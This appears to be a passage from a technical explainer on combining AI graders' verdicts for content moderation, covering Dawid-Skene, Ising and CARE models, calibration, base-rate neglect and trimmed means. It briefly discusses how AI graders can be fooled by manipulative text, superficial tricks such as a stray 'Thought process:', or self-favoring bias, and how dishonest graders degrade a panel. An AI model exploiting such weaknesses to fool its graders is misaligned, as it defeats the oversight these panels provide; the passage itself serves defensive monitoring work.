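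Operators can get by with fewer items if they assume a simple structure. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each grader's error rates, and it is still a standard baseline. It assumes conditional independence and needs no labels. For yes-or-no votes it works as follows:

1. Give each item a provisional probability of being a violation, such as the share of graders that voted "violation".
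2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels. Use them to estimate the base rate $\pi$, each grader's hit rate $\alpha_j$ (the share of violations it flags) and the share of harmless items it clears, $\beta_j$.
3. Put these estimates into Bayes' formula to get a new probability for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result is a weighted vote, in which a vote for "violation" by grader $j$ raises the log-odds, relative to a vote for "harmless", by

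$$w_j = \log\frac{\alpha_j\beta_j}{(1-\alpha_j)(1-\beta_j)}.$$

With labels, the operator can skip the repetition and count each grader's errors directly.

The method fails badly when graders share errors, because it fits whatever hidden category best explains the votes. Suppose half of all items are violations. Three graders are copies of one another and are right 70% of the time. Two others are right 90% of the time, independently of each other and of the copies. The best explanation for three votes that always match is that they are always correct. With enough items, the method therefore rates the copies as 100% accurate and the two good graders as 66% accurate. Its verdicts are right 70% of the time, while either good grader alone would be right 90% of the time.

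In this example, once the operator has counted the true error rates from the labels, the weighted vote is right on 93.6% of items, which is the best possible. Its probabilities can still be wrong. When the two good graders disagree, the copies decide the verdict, and the formula gives that verdict a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.70 because it counts the copies as three independent graders.

The method can also do worse than a majority vote on real panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, it scored 70.7% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote.

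### Adding terms for pairs of graders

The Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, adds a term for each pair of graders. Balasubramanian and colleagues use it for votes $J_j$, where 1 means "violation" and 0 means "harmless". For each state $y$,

$$P(J\mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j + \sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Big).$$

The number $h_j$ measures how readily grader $j$ votes "violation". A positive $W_{jk}$ means that graders $j$ and $k$ vote "violation" together more often than their separate tendencies would produce. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a violation are a constant, plus a weight for each "violation" vote, plus an adjustment for each pair of such votes. If each $W_{jk}$ is the same for violations and harmless items, the adjustments are zero and a weighted vote is optimal. Its weights still differ from Dawid and Skene's because they account for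 dependence between graders.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three graders, in which the first and third usually agree and the second usually differs from them. The base rate is 50%. When only the second and third vote "violation", the correct probability of a violation is 0.038, but a formula that assumes independence gives 0.968, even with the correct error rates for each grader. This combination of votes occurs on 0.25% of items. Over all combinations, the best rule is right 86.2% of the time and the formula that assumes independence is right 83.8% of the time.

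In one case that fits their theorem on very large panels, this gap persists however many graders the operator adds. On harmless items, 30% of the graders vote "violation". On four fifths of violations, 90% vote "violation", but on the remaining fifth only 10% do, perhaps because the text misleads almost every grader. Each grader is better than chance. A weighted vote that assumes independence counts a 10% share as strong evidence that the item is harmless, so it misses a fifth of all violations. The best rule classifies these items as violations, because a 10% share occurs only on violations, and its error rate approaches zero as the panel grows.

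Their experiments used six AI models as graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The tasks were to judge whether a passage answers a question (up to 2,500 items), whether a comment is toxic (up to 3,000) and whether a summary is correct (up to 1,000). They fitted every combining model to these items without labels, and used labels only to measure accuracy.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
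|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, same pair terms for both states | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, separate pair terms for each state | 90% | 79% | 68% |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain comes from better weights and little from separate pair terms. The comparison leaves out the best single grader, and Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the models' settings by hand for the best performance, so an operator should expect smaller gains.

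An operator with labels can fit rules of the same form by logistic regression, a standard method that chooses all the weights together. In the example with three copies, it would give them the combined weight of one grader and return the correct 0.70. If the chosen form is right, the extra loss from estimating $C$ numbers is again at most about $C/(4N)$ in large samples. For nine graders that vote yes or no, this gives:

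| Rule | Numbers to fit | Estimation cost with 500 labels | With 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight for each grader | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| The same, and one for each pair | 46 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |
| Full lookup table | 512 | No useful limit | 0.026 |

With 500 labels, pair terms are therefore worth adding only if the dependence between graders is strong. Shrinking the pair terms towards zero can reduce the estimation error they add.

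### CARE and hidden common causes

If all the graders like long responses, a single hidden factor can explain the links between every pair of them. *CARE* models the graders' scores as the joint effect of an item's quality and a few such factors. The version for numerical scores has four steps:

1. Calculate how each pair of graders' scores vary together once the other graders' scores are held fixed.
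2. Split this pattern into a few direct links between particular graders and a small number of hidden factors that affect many graders.
3. Assume that the strongest hidden factor is quality, and treat the others as sources of bias.
4. Score each item with weights based on how strongly each grader responds to the quality factor.

A second version, for votes and preferences, sorts the graders into three groups with no strong direct links between the groups. It uses how the groups' judgements vary together to estimate the graders' typical scores for each combination of quality (high or low) and bias (present or absent). It then applies Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an item is good.

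Most of the risk is in step 3. If length influences the graders more than quality does, the method will measure length instead of quality. A small labelled set can guard against this, because the operator only has to choose among a few factors. *CARE* offers this as an alternative to the default rule.

The experiments used 11 to 20 small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, on 12 datasets. On all six datasets with numerical scores, the first version had the lowest error, between 5% and 33% below the plain average's. The other six datasets gave these accuracies:

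| Dataset | Average | Dawid and Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The second version beat the average on every dataset, while the first lost to it on three. Dawid and Skene's method did little better than chance on the two PKU datasets, which compare pairs of chatbot responses. Another test used wrong answers containing tricks such as a stray semicolon or the words "Thought process:". Depending on the trick, a majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of them, and the second version accepted 0% to 50%.

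The gains were much smaller in a later comparison with stronger graders. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, drew 100 random panels of five from ten models and measured how well the combined scores correlated with human ratings on three benchmarks. With 50 items, neither CARE nor Dawid and Skene's method beat the plain average on any benchmark. With all the items (360 to 19,725), both beat it on all three, but only by 0.003 to 0.018.

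Ahn's own method beat the average at both sizes, by 0.005 to 0.027. Because it uses the order of the ratings, it fits only five numbers per grader on a five-point scale, compared with 20 for Dawid and Skene's method. Ahn also shows that such a method beats the average only above a break-even number of items. When graders differ little in reliability, halving the differences roughly quadruples that number. The method still assumes conditional independence and learns without labels, so its results keep any bias that all the graders share.

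### Testing a fitted rule on held-out items

An operator can't tell from these results which rule will work best for their own panel, but the plain average is a strong candidate. Lin and Chen report that simple averages have beaten more sophisticated methods so often that forecasters call this the "forecast combination puzzle". One common explanation is too little data, since several well-known studies had between 24 and 100 past events.

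The operator can settle the matter with a direct comparison:

1. Run every grader on all the labelled items, then split the items at random into two halves. Keep near-duplicates in the same half.
2. On the first half, fit each candidate rule and pick the best single grader.
3. On the second half, compute the squared loss of each fitted rule, the chosen grader and the plain average.
4. For each item, subtract the fitted rule's loss from the loss of the rule it has to beat. Average these differences, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of items to get a standard error.
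5. Adopt the fitted rule only if it beats both the single grader and the average by at least two standard errors.

The difference between two rules' squared losses equals the difference between their extra losses over the omniscient benchmark, because the benchmark's loss cancels in the subtraction. The operator can therefore compare this difference with the regret bounds without knowing the benchmark's loss.

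For A and B with unrelated false alarms, the correctly fitted rule beats the average by 0.029, and the per-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.095. With 200 held-out items the standard error is 0.007, so the advantage is clear. With the same standard deviation, confirming an advantage of 0.005 would take about 1,500 held-out items.

The result from a single split of the labelled items can be due to luck. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) repeats an even split 100 times and compares common rules with versions whose probabilities were recalibrated on the first half. An operator can do the same to see how much the result depends on the split, but the splits reuse the same items, so they are not 100 independent tests.

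The operator has to divide a fixed supply of labels between fitting rules and choosing among them. For the same reason, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats another grader as worth adding only if there are enough fitting labels to learn what it contributes and enough held-out labels to confirm it. Extra graders do not always help. In *VoirDire* (2026), going from the smallest panel to the full one improved a fitted rule on 11 of 12 datasets, but on Review-5K, a set of peer reviews, the rule's average error rose from 1.60 to 1.86.

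### When the graders or the items change

Lin and Chen assume that future items come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A held-out test relies on the same assumption, so a rule can pass it and still fail a month later if the distribution has changed.

Suppose the operator fits a rule to A and B while their false alarms are unrelated, and the rule returns 0.9 when both report 0.5. B's provider then replaces the underlying model, and B becomes a copy of A. The rule now counts A's evidence twice, and its extra loss rises to 0.032. The operator can detect the change without new labels, because two reports of 0.5 become almost twice as common. The old labels remain valid, so the operator can refit the rule by running the new B on the same labelled items.

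Labels can go out of date when the items change. If violations fall from 10% of responses to 1% and the graders behave as before, two reports of 0.5 should combine to 0.45, but the fitted rule still returns 0.9. When only the base rate has changed, the operator can correct the output by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. The operator needs the same correction from the start if the labelled set has a higher proportion of violations than normal traffic, as it often does when people collect violations on purpose.

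Some changes cannot be detected from the graders' reports alone. In the earlier example of a shared error, nine graders read the same cue, which points to the right answer on 80% of items, and a well-fitted rule returns about 0.8 or 0.2. If users change how they write and the cue no longer predicts the right answer, the graders' votes can look the same as before. The rule's extra loss is then 0.09, four times the floor for two independent graders.

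Only fresh labels would reveal this, but a few are enough. Among 40 newly labelled items, the rule should get about 32 right, give or take 2.5, but it would now get only about 20 right. An operator who labels a small random sample every week can catch a failure this large quickly, though smaller changes will take longer to detect.

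## Graders that do not reason as Bayesians

The regret bounds and Bayes' formula take each report at face value. If a grader reports 0.7, they assume that 70% of the items on which it has this evidence are violations. AI graders can break this assumption in several ways, and the damage depends on how they break it. (Worked figures are again original calculations unless a source is named.)

### Evidence from judging research proposals

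*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Each of the 92 labels came from one researcher who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, felt strongly confident, and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%.

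With 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 40% and 60%. Only Fable 5 scored above this range, and only slightly. The scores below 50% could be due to luck.

The labels are opinions, and the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs before discussion and filtering. A low score could therefore mean that a model has poor judgement or that it values different things. Models can be much better at other research skills. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight research problems and scored them on the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing power. Skill at doing research is therefore weak evidence that a model can grade proposals.

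*TASTE* also found that models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when shown the same two proposals in the opposite order. The order carries no information about quality, so a Bayesian grader would ignore it. If a stated probability moves from 0.45 to 0.70, at least one of the two numbers is 0.125 or more away from the correct probability. The mean squared error over the two orders is then at least 0.0156, about two thirds of the regret floor for two independent Bayesian graders.

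An operator can remove this inconsistency by asking in both orders and averaging, as Baig and colleagues did when they measured accuracy. But the models whose answers changed most with the order still tended to score worse after averaging.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. A panel of these models would share the bias, so combining their reports would not remove it.

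### Why a grader below chance breaks the bounds

A Bayesian grader that reports a probability $x$ of a violation is right with probability $x$ if it votes "violation" and $1-x$ if it votes "harmless". It can always choose the vote that is more likely to be right, so its long-run accuracy is at least 50%. If its accuracy is exactly 50%, it must report 0.5 every time. A model that is right half the time but reports 0.9 or 0.1 therefore doesn't meet the assumption that graders are Bayesian.

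Graders that consistently do worse than chance cause more damage. Suppose two independent graders are each right 80% of the time and report 0.8 or 0.2, with a base rate of 50%. A software fault then swaps the meanings of "violation" and "harmless" in both graders' output. When both report 0.8, the correct combined probability is 0.06, but the log-odds rule returns 0.81. The rule's extra loss, averaged over all items, is 0.38. For Bayesian graders it is guaranteed to be at most 0.0226, and always answering 0.5 would have an extra loss of at most 0.25.

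The omniscient benchmark makes this worse, because it is computed with knowledge of the swap and can reverse it. Reversed reports are as informative as correct ones, but only to an operator who knows they are reversed. The operator can't learn this from unlabelled reports, because two graders that are each right 20% of the time agree as often as two that are each right 80% of the time. Ai and colleagues therefore had to assume that graders are better than chance in order to estimate accuracy from agreement.

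With labels, the operator can reverse the verdicts of a grader that does worse than chance, but a low score on a small test is not a good reason to do so. A model with no skill would score 45% or lower on 92 pairs about one time in six. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 45% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 400 labelled pairs.

### Calibrated reports with any pattern of dependence

A weaker assumption is that every grader is calibrated, with no restriction on how the graders depend on one another. Guo and colleagues show in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* that the operator can learn a surprising amount from calibration when they see how often each combination of reports occurs.

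Calibration turns their example of the two rain forecasters into equations for $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the rates of rain in the first, middle and last thirds of the period. The first forecaster's reports require

$$\frac{r_1+r_2}{2}=\frac13,\qquad r_3=\frac23,$$

and the second's require

$$r_1=\frac23,\qquad \frac{r_2+r_3}{2}=\frac13.$$

The only solution has $r_2=0$, although neither forecaster ever reported a probability below 1/3.

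The same reasoning works for graders A and B. Each marks 20% of responses 0.5, and calibration means that half of those are violations and none of the others are. Violations therefore make up 10% of responses, and both graders mark every one of them 0.5. If both graders report 0.5 on a share $w$ of responses, the right combined probability for those responses is $0.1/w$, which is 0.9 if their false alarms are unrelated and 0.5 if the graders are copies of each other. The operator can count $w$ without labels, and doesn't need a separate estimate of the base rate or an assumption about independence.

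This calculation is sensitive to small errors in calibration. If the true share of violations for each report can differ from the stated probability by two percentage points, the answer for unrelated false alarms can be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.94. The main reason is that each grader reports 0 on 800 of 1,000 responses, so a two-point error there can mean 16 missed violations.

Calibration usually leaves a range even when it is exact. The graders that share a misleading cue report 0.74 or 0.26. Both report 0.74 on 41% of items, both report 0.26 on another 41%, and they disagree on the rest. If $t$ is the share of violations among items on which they disagree, calibration implies that the share among items with two reports of 0.74 is

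$$\frac{0.37-0.09\,t}{0.41}.$$

Since $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1, this share lies between 0.68 and 0.90. The correct figure is 0.79, and Bayes' formula for independent graders gives 0.89. An operator who sends items to a reviewer when the share is above 0.6 can safely send these. If the threshold is 0.85, calibration does not determine whether to send them.

In general, let $e$ be a combination of reports, $P(e)$ the share of items on which it occurs and $\rho(e)$ the unknown share of violations among them. Calibration requires, for every grader $i$ and every report $v$,

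$$\sum_{e:\,e_i=v}P(e)\,\big(\rho(e)-v\big)=0.$$

Guo and colleagues look for the decision rule with the highest payoff under the worst $\rho$ that satisfies these equations. For a fixed decision rule, finding the worst $\rho$ means minimizing a linear function under linear constraints, which is a linear program. Every such program has a dual, a maximization problem with the same value. Replacing the minimization with its dual gives a single linear program that finds the best rule.

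With two graders, ten possible reports each and two actions, the program has 340 variables and 540 constraints, which any standard solver can handle. But its size grows with the number of combinations of reports, and nine such graders can produce a billion combinations.

The resulting rule guarantees at least as much as the best single grader, because following that grader is one of the available rules. It may guarantee no more, as in an example from Guo and colleagues where one expert reports 1/3 or 2/3, the other reports 1/6 or 3/4, and their signals are conditionally independent. Someone who knew this could earn 1.667 per item, while calibration alone guarantees 1.643, exactly what following the second expert alone earns.

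Guo and colleagues also show that an operator can learn such a rule without seeing any outcomes. After each item, the operator updates the estimated frequency of every combination of reports and solves the linear program again. The early estimates may not satisfy the calibration equations exactly, so the program penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. The average shortfall from the best guarantee goes to zero as the number of items grows.

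This works only if combinations of reports arrive at random from a fixed distribution. It fails for the rain forecasters if the days come in their original order, because for the first third the operator sees only one combination of forecasts and cannot know what will follow. If the operator also sees outcomes, it is better to learn the best action for each combination directly, for example by fitting a lookup table.

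The method suits an operator who has calibration results for each grader from separate tests and many unlabelled items that all the graders have judged. The operator still needs some labels, because calibration cannot be confirmed from the graders' reports alone.

### Graders that underweight the base rate

People often give too little weight to how common something is. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 15% of people and a test that is 80% accurate. A patient who tests positive has a 41% chance of having the disease, but many people would say 80%.

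Their model measures this neglect with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of grader $i$'s evidence, the grader's report satisfies

$$\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}=\ell_i+\lambda\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

A Bayesian grader has $\lambda=1$. A grader with $\lambda=0$ reports as if the base rate were 50%.

Neglect makes a single grader worse, but it can make a pair better. Two Bayesian reports count the base rate twice, so the operator has to subtract one copy without knowing how large it is. If $\lambda=1/2$, each report contains half a copy and simply adding the two log-odds gives the right answer:

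$$\log\frac{\hat{x}}{1-\hat{x}}=\log\frac{x_1}{1-x_1}+\log\frac{x_2}{1-x_2}+(1-2\lambda)\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

When A and B are Bayesian and their false alarms are unrelated, both report 0.5 on the doubtful responses, whether 10% of all responses are violations or, in the mirror case, 90%. If both graders instead have $\lambda=1/2$, they report 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the mirror case. Adding their log-odds then gives the correct probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1.

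Kong and colleagues prove that, as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the regret of any fixed rule can fall at first, but once it starts to rise it never falls again. They also extend the two-structure argument of Arieli and colleagues to give a V-shaped lower bound on the regret of every rule. The values below come from their formula.

| Weight on the base rate, $\lambda$ | Floor on regret for two independent graders |
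|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.0225 |

The floor is highest at $\lambda=0$. Two graders with no evidence would then report 0.5 whether violations were rare or common, so the operator would learn nothing about the base rate.

An operator who doesn't know $\lambda$ can use Kong and colleagues' *base rate balancing* rule, which replaces the base rate in the formula above with the average report and assumes a fixed value of $\lambda$. With an assumed value of 0.7, the rule's regret is within about 0.013 of the lowest possible for every true $\lambda$. The gap can reach 0.062 for the plain average and at least 0.051 for the average-prior rule, which is base rate balancing with an assumed $\lambda$ of 1.

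Kong and colleagues tested the model on 291 people. The participants knew the mix of red and blue balls in two boxes and the chance that each box had been chosen. They saw the color of one ball and estimated the probability that it came from the left box.

| Type of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | 12% |
| Ignored the base rate completely | 5% |
| Between these two | 25% |
| Outside this range | 57% |

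The last group includes the 19% of answers that repeated the base rate and ignored the ball. When Kong and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for each person, the average was 0.45, close to the ideal value for a pair.

But the benefit did not appear in the full sample. Simply averaging pairs of answers gave a mean squared distance of 0.063 from the benchmark, and every balancing rule did worse. Simply averaging Bayesian answers to the same questions would have given 0.009. Most people's mistakes did not follow the model, so an average $\lambda$ close to 0.5 helped little. When all the answers in a pair lay between complete neglect and Bayesian reasoning, adding the log-odds gave 0.0063, slightly better than the 0.0068 that the best tested rule achieved with Bayesian answers.

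An operator can measure $\lambda$ for an AI grader by changing the base rate stated in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 30% should raise a Bayesian grader's log-odds by 1.35. If the grader's reported probability for one item moves from 0.50 to 0.66, its log-odds have risen by 0.66, which implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.5. If the estimate of $\lambda$ varies widely between items, the grader does not fit the model.

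For $n$ graders, the factor $1-2\lambda$ in the formula becomes $1-n\lambda$. This factor also multiplies any error in the operator's base rate. With nine graders, the error counts eight times if they are Bayesian but only once if they leave out the base rate. An operator could therefore tell the graders to assume that half of all items are violations, and add the real base rate at the end. To check that the graders comply, the operator can mention different real rates in the prompt and see whether the reports stay the same.

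### Dishonest and arbitrary reports

A grader's report may also have no stable relation to its evidence. A response could contain text that manipulates the grader, or the grader could favor outputs from copies of itself. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies the worst case, in which $k$ of $n$ experts know the true state, see all the other votes and coordinate their own.

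The other experts vote honestly and share the same hit rate and false alarm rate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The operator sees only the number of votes for each answer. Guo and Kong measure loss as the distance between the output and the truth, so an output of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3 if the item is a violation. Their benchmark is the best use of the honest votes.

The best rule is a *trimmed mean*, which discards the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest reports and averages the rest. If six of nine graders vote "violation" and one grader may be dishonest, the operator removes one vote from each side and averages the other seven to get 5/7, or 0.71.

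A short calculation gives the regret. In the worst case, all $k$ dishonest graders vote for the wrong answer. Trimming removes $k$ wrong votes, so the number left equals the number of honest mistakes. If each honest grader errs at a rate $\epsilon$, there are $(n-k)\epsilon$ honest mistakes on average among the $n-2k$ remaining votes. With $\gamma=k/n$ as the dishonest share, the regret is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{1-2\gamma}.$$

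The harm dishonest graders do depends only on their share of the panel. One in nine does as much harm as 100 in 900, so a larger panel helps only if a smaller share of it is dishonest. The figures in the table are for a base rate of 50% and honest graders that are right on 80% of violations and 80% of harmless responses.

| Dishonest graders among nine | Regret of the best rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
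| 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50, by ignoring the panel |

With no dishonest graders, the regret is one grader's error rate, as it is for the random-expert rule. The trimmed mean remains the best rule under two conditions. First, on both violations and harmless responses, there must on average be at least as many honest graders voting correctly as there are dishonest graders. Second, the trimmed mean must have a lower regret than giving the same answer for every item. Panels that look for rare violations can easily fail the second condition. Graders like A flag every violation and one in nine harmless responses, so at a 10% base rate they err on 10% of items. Always answering "harmless" has the same error rate, so with even one dishonest grader it is better to ignore the panel.

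The operator also has to guess $k$. In the panel of nine with one dishonest grader, trimming one vote from each side gives a regret of 0.23. Trimming none gives 0.29 and trimming two gives 0.27, so a moderate error in $k$ raises the regret relatively little.

Under squared loss, the best rule gives less extreme answers. For the same panel, it returns 0.77 when at least eight graders vote "violation" and 0.23 when at most one does, and it rises linearly in between. These end points depend on the base rate and the honest graders' error rates. Guo and Kong prove that an operator who knows none of these rates can do no better than always answering 0.5.

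They tested the cautious rule for squared loss on 100 image classifiers, to which they added dishonest ones. When the added classifiers always voted against the honest majority, the cautious rule had the lowest regret, majority vote came close, and plain averaging became much worse as the number of dishonest classifiers grew. When only a few classifiers were added and they voted at random, plain averaging did better than the cautious rule.

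Probability reports are far easier to attack than votes. Guo and Kong prove that one dishonest expert raises the lowest possible regret to 1/4, no matter how many honest, conditionally independent experts there are. In their example, one honest expert knows the answer and reports 0 or 1, while the other honest experts know nothing and report 0.5. The dishonest expert reports the opposite of the informed one, so the operator always sees one 0, one 1 and 0.5 from everyone else.

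Rules that give extra weight to extreme reports are especially vulnerable to faulty graders, because a single mistaken 0 can override the rest of the panel. An operator can limit the damage by capping how extreme a report can be. Suppose one grader reports 0.9 and a faulty one reports 0.001. The log-odds rule returns 0.08, but it returns 0.40 if the operator first raises any report below 0.05 to 0.05. The cap discards some evidence when an extreme report is justified.

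The share of dishonest AI graders may change abruptly. A manipulative passage that works on one model may work on most of the panel, and trimming one or two votes would then be useless.

### What recalibration repairs

An operator with labels can recalibrate each grader by replacing its report with the share of violations among labelled items that received that report. If 60% of the items that a grader marks 0.9 are violations, 0.9 becomes 0.6. This corrects overconfidence and reverses the reports of a grader that is consistently worse than chance. It also corrects base-rate neglect completely when the base rate is fixed, because neglect then shifts every report's log-odds by the same amount.

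Recalibration does not recover evidence that a grader failed to use. If a grader gives the same report on strong and weak items, the recalibrated report will still be the same for both. Recalibration also does not help against a dishonest grader, which can report honestly on the labelled items and dishonestly afterwards.

Recalibrating graders one at a time leaves the dependence between them unchanged. The graders that read the same misleading cue are already calibrated, so recalibration does not change their reports. When nine of them report 0.74, Bayes' formula for independent graders still gives 0.9999, although the correct probability is 0.80. The bounds for independent graders apply only if the recalibrated reports are conditionally independent.

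The guarantee for two graders with shared evidence applies the two-grader bound within each topic, so the reports must be calibrated within each topic, not just overall. A grader can be calibrated over all traffic while its reports are too low for questions about medicines and too high for everything else. Calibration across many such subgroups is called *multicalibration*, and checking it requires labels from each subgroup.

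Even when every grader is perfectly calibrated, their average generally is not. Guo and colleagues note that Ranjan and Gneiting showed this for forecasts in 2010. For example, when A and B have unrelated false alarms, items with an average score of 0.5 are violations 90% of the time, and items with an average of 0.25 never are.

A short proof shows that this is unavoidable whenever graders disagree. If a report $x$ is calibrated, then $E[\omega x]=E[x^2]$, because among items with report $x$ the state averages $x$. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of $n$ calibrated reports. Then

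$$E[\omega\bar{x}]-E[\bar{x}^2]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E[x_i^2]-E[\bar{x}^2]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E\big[(x_i-\bar{x})^2\big].$$

The right side measures how much the graders disagree, so it is zero only if they always give the same report. Otherwise the left side is positive, whereas it would be zero if the average were calibrated. The average therefore tends to be too close to the base rate, which is why extremizing often helps.

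The operator can instead recalibrate the combined output. For the nine graders that read the same cue, replacing each output with the observed share of violations turns 0.9999 into 0.80. Recalibration needs labelled items that the whole panel has judged, but far fewer than a full lookup table, because the operator fits one curve instead of an entry for every combination. But when different combinations produce the same output, recalibration gives them all the same probability, even if their true shares of violations differ.

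Without labels for the whole panel, an operator may be unable to guarantee a calibrated output that improves on a single grader. For example, an operator might have two of the graders that report 0.74 or 0.26, and know only that each is calibrated and how often each pair of reports occurs. The share of violations after two reports of 0.74 could then be anything from 0.68 to 0.90, so no single number in that range is certain to be calibrated. The operator can return 0.74 whenever the first grader does, but cannot guarantee that any output above 0.74 is calibrated.

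In other cases an improvement is possible, as with the rain forecasters, where the middle third can safely receive a forecast of 0. Finding an improvement means constructing a new calibrated expert that is at least as useful as a chosen grader for every decision. If the new expert may randomize its reports, efficient algorithms can find one that is nearly optimal for a given proper scoring rule. If its reports must be deterministic, even deciding whether a suitable expert exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.
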